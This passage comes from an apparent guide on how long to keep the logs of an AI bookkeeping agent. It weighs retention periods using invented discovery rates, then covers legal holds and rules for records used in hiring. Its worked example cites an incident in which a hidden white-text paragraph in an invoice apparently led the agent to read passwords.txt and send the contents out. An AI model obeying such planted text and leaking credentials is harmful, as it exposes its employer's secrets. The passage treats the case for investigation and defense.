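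| Contents of credential files | Keyed fingerprint only | A full copy would create another target |
| Debugging traces | 14 days | Developers rarely need them for longer |

The 90-day limit is the hardest to choose. Suppose the employer expects to discover half of all incidents within 30 days, 80% within 90 days and 95% within 13 months. These percentages are invented, but a company can replace them with its own estimates.

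| Retention of prompts and replies | Incidents discovered in time | Runs in storage at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 21 |
| 90 days | 80% | 62 |
| 13 months | 95% | 271 |

Extending the period from 90 days to 13 months would preserve the text for another 15% of incidents. If the company has one serious incident every five years, the text would be preserved for an additional 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 incidents a year, or about one every 33 years. But the company would always be holding more than four times as many of the bookkeeper's conversations. The extension is not worthwhile for this agent, though it might be for an agent that makes payments.

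A year of the brief action records, by contrast, takes up only about 5 MB, at about 500 bytes for each of 43 actions, and reveals much less about the bookkeeper. If someone discovers the theft after eight months, the records will still show the read of `passwords.txt` and a message with a matching fingerprint. The investigator can get the white paragraph from the archived invoice if the archive holds the original file, because a printout would lose the white text. Without the bookkeeper's exact request, though, the investigator will find it harder to rule out that a vague instruction contributed.

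The employer also needs a way to suspend deletion. As soon as someone reports a possible theft, one person should be able to preserve every record of the affected runs until the investigation ends. That person should contact the model's provider the same day, since the provider may delete any copy it holds in less than 30 days.

If the employer later uses the agent to rank job applicants, the table's 90-day limit would be too short from 2 December 2027 for any prompts and replies that form part of the system's automatic logs. Applicants may also have more than six months to bring a claim, so the employer should base the retention period for those records on the local deadline for claims.
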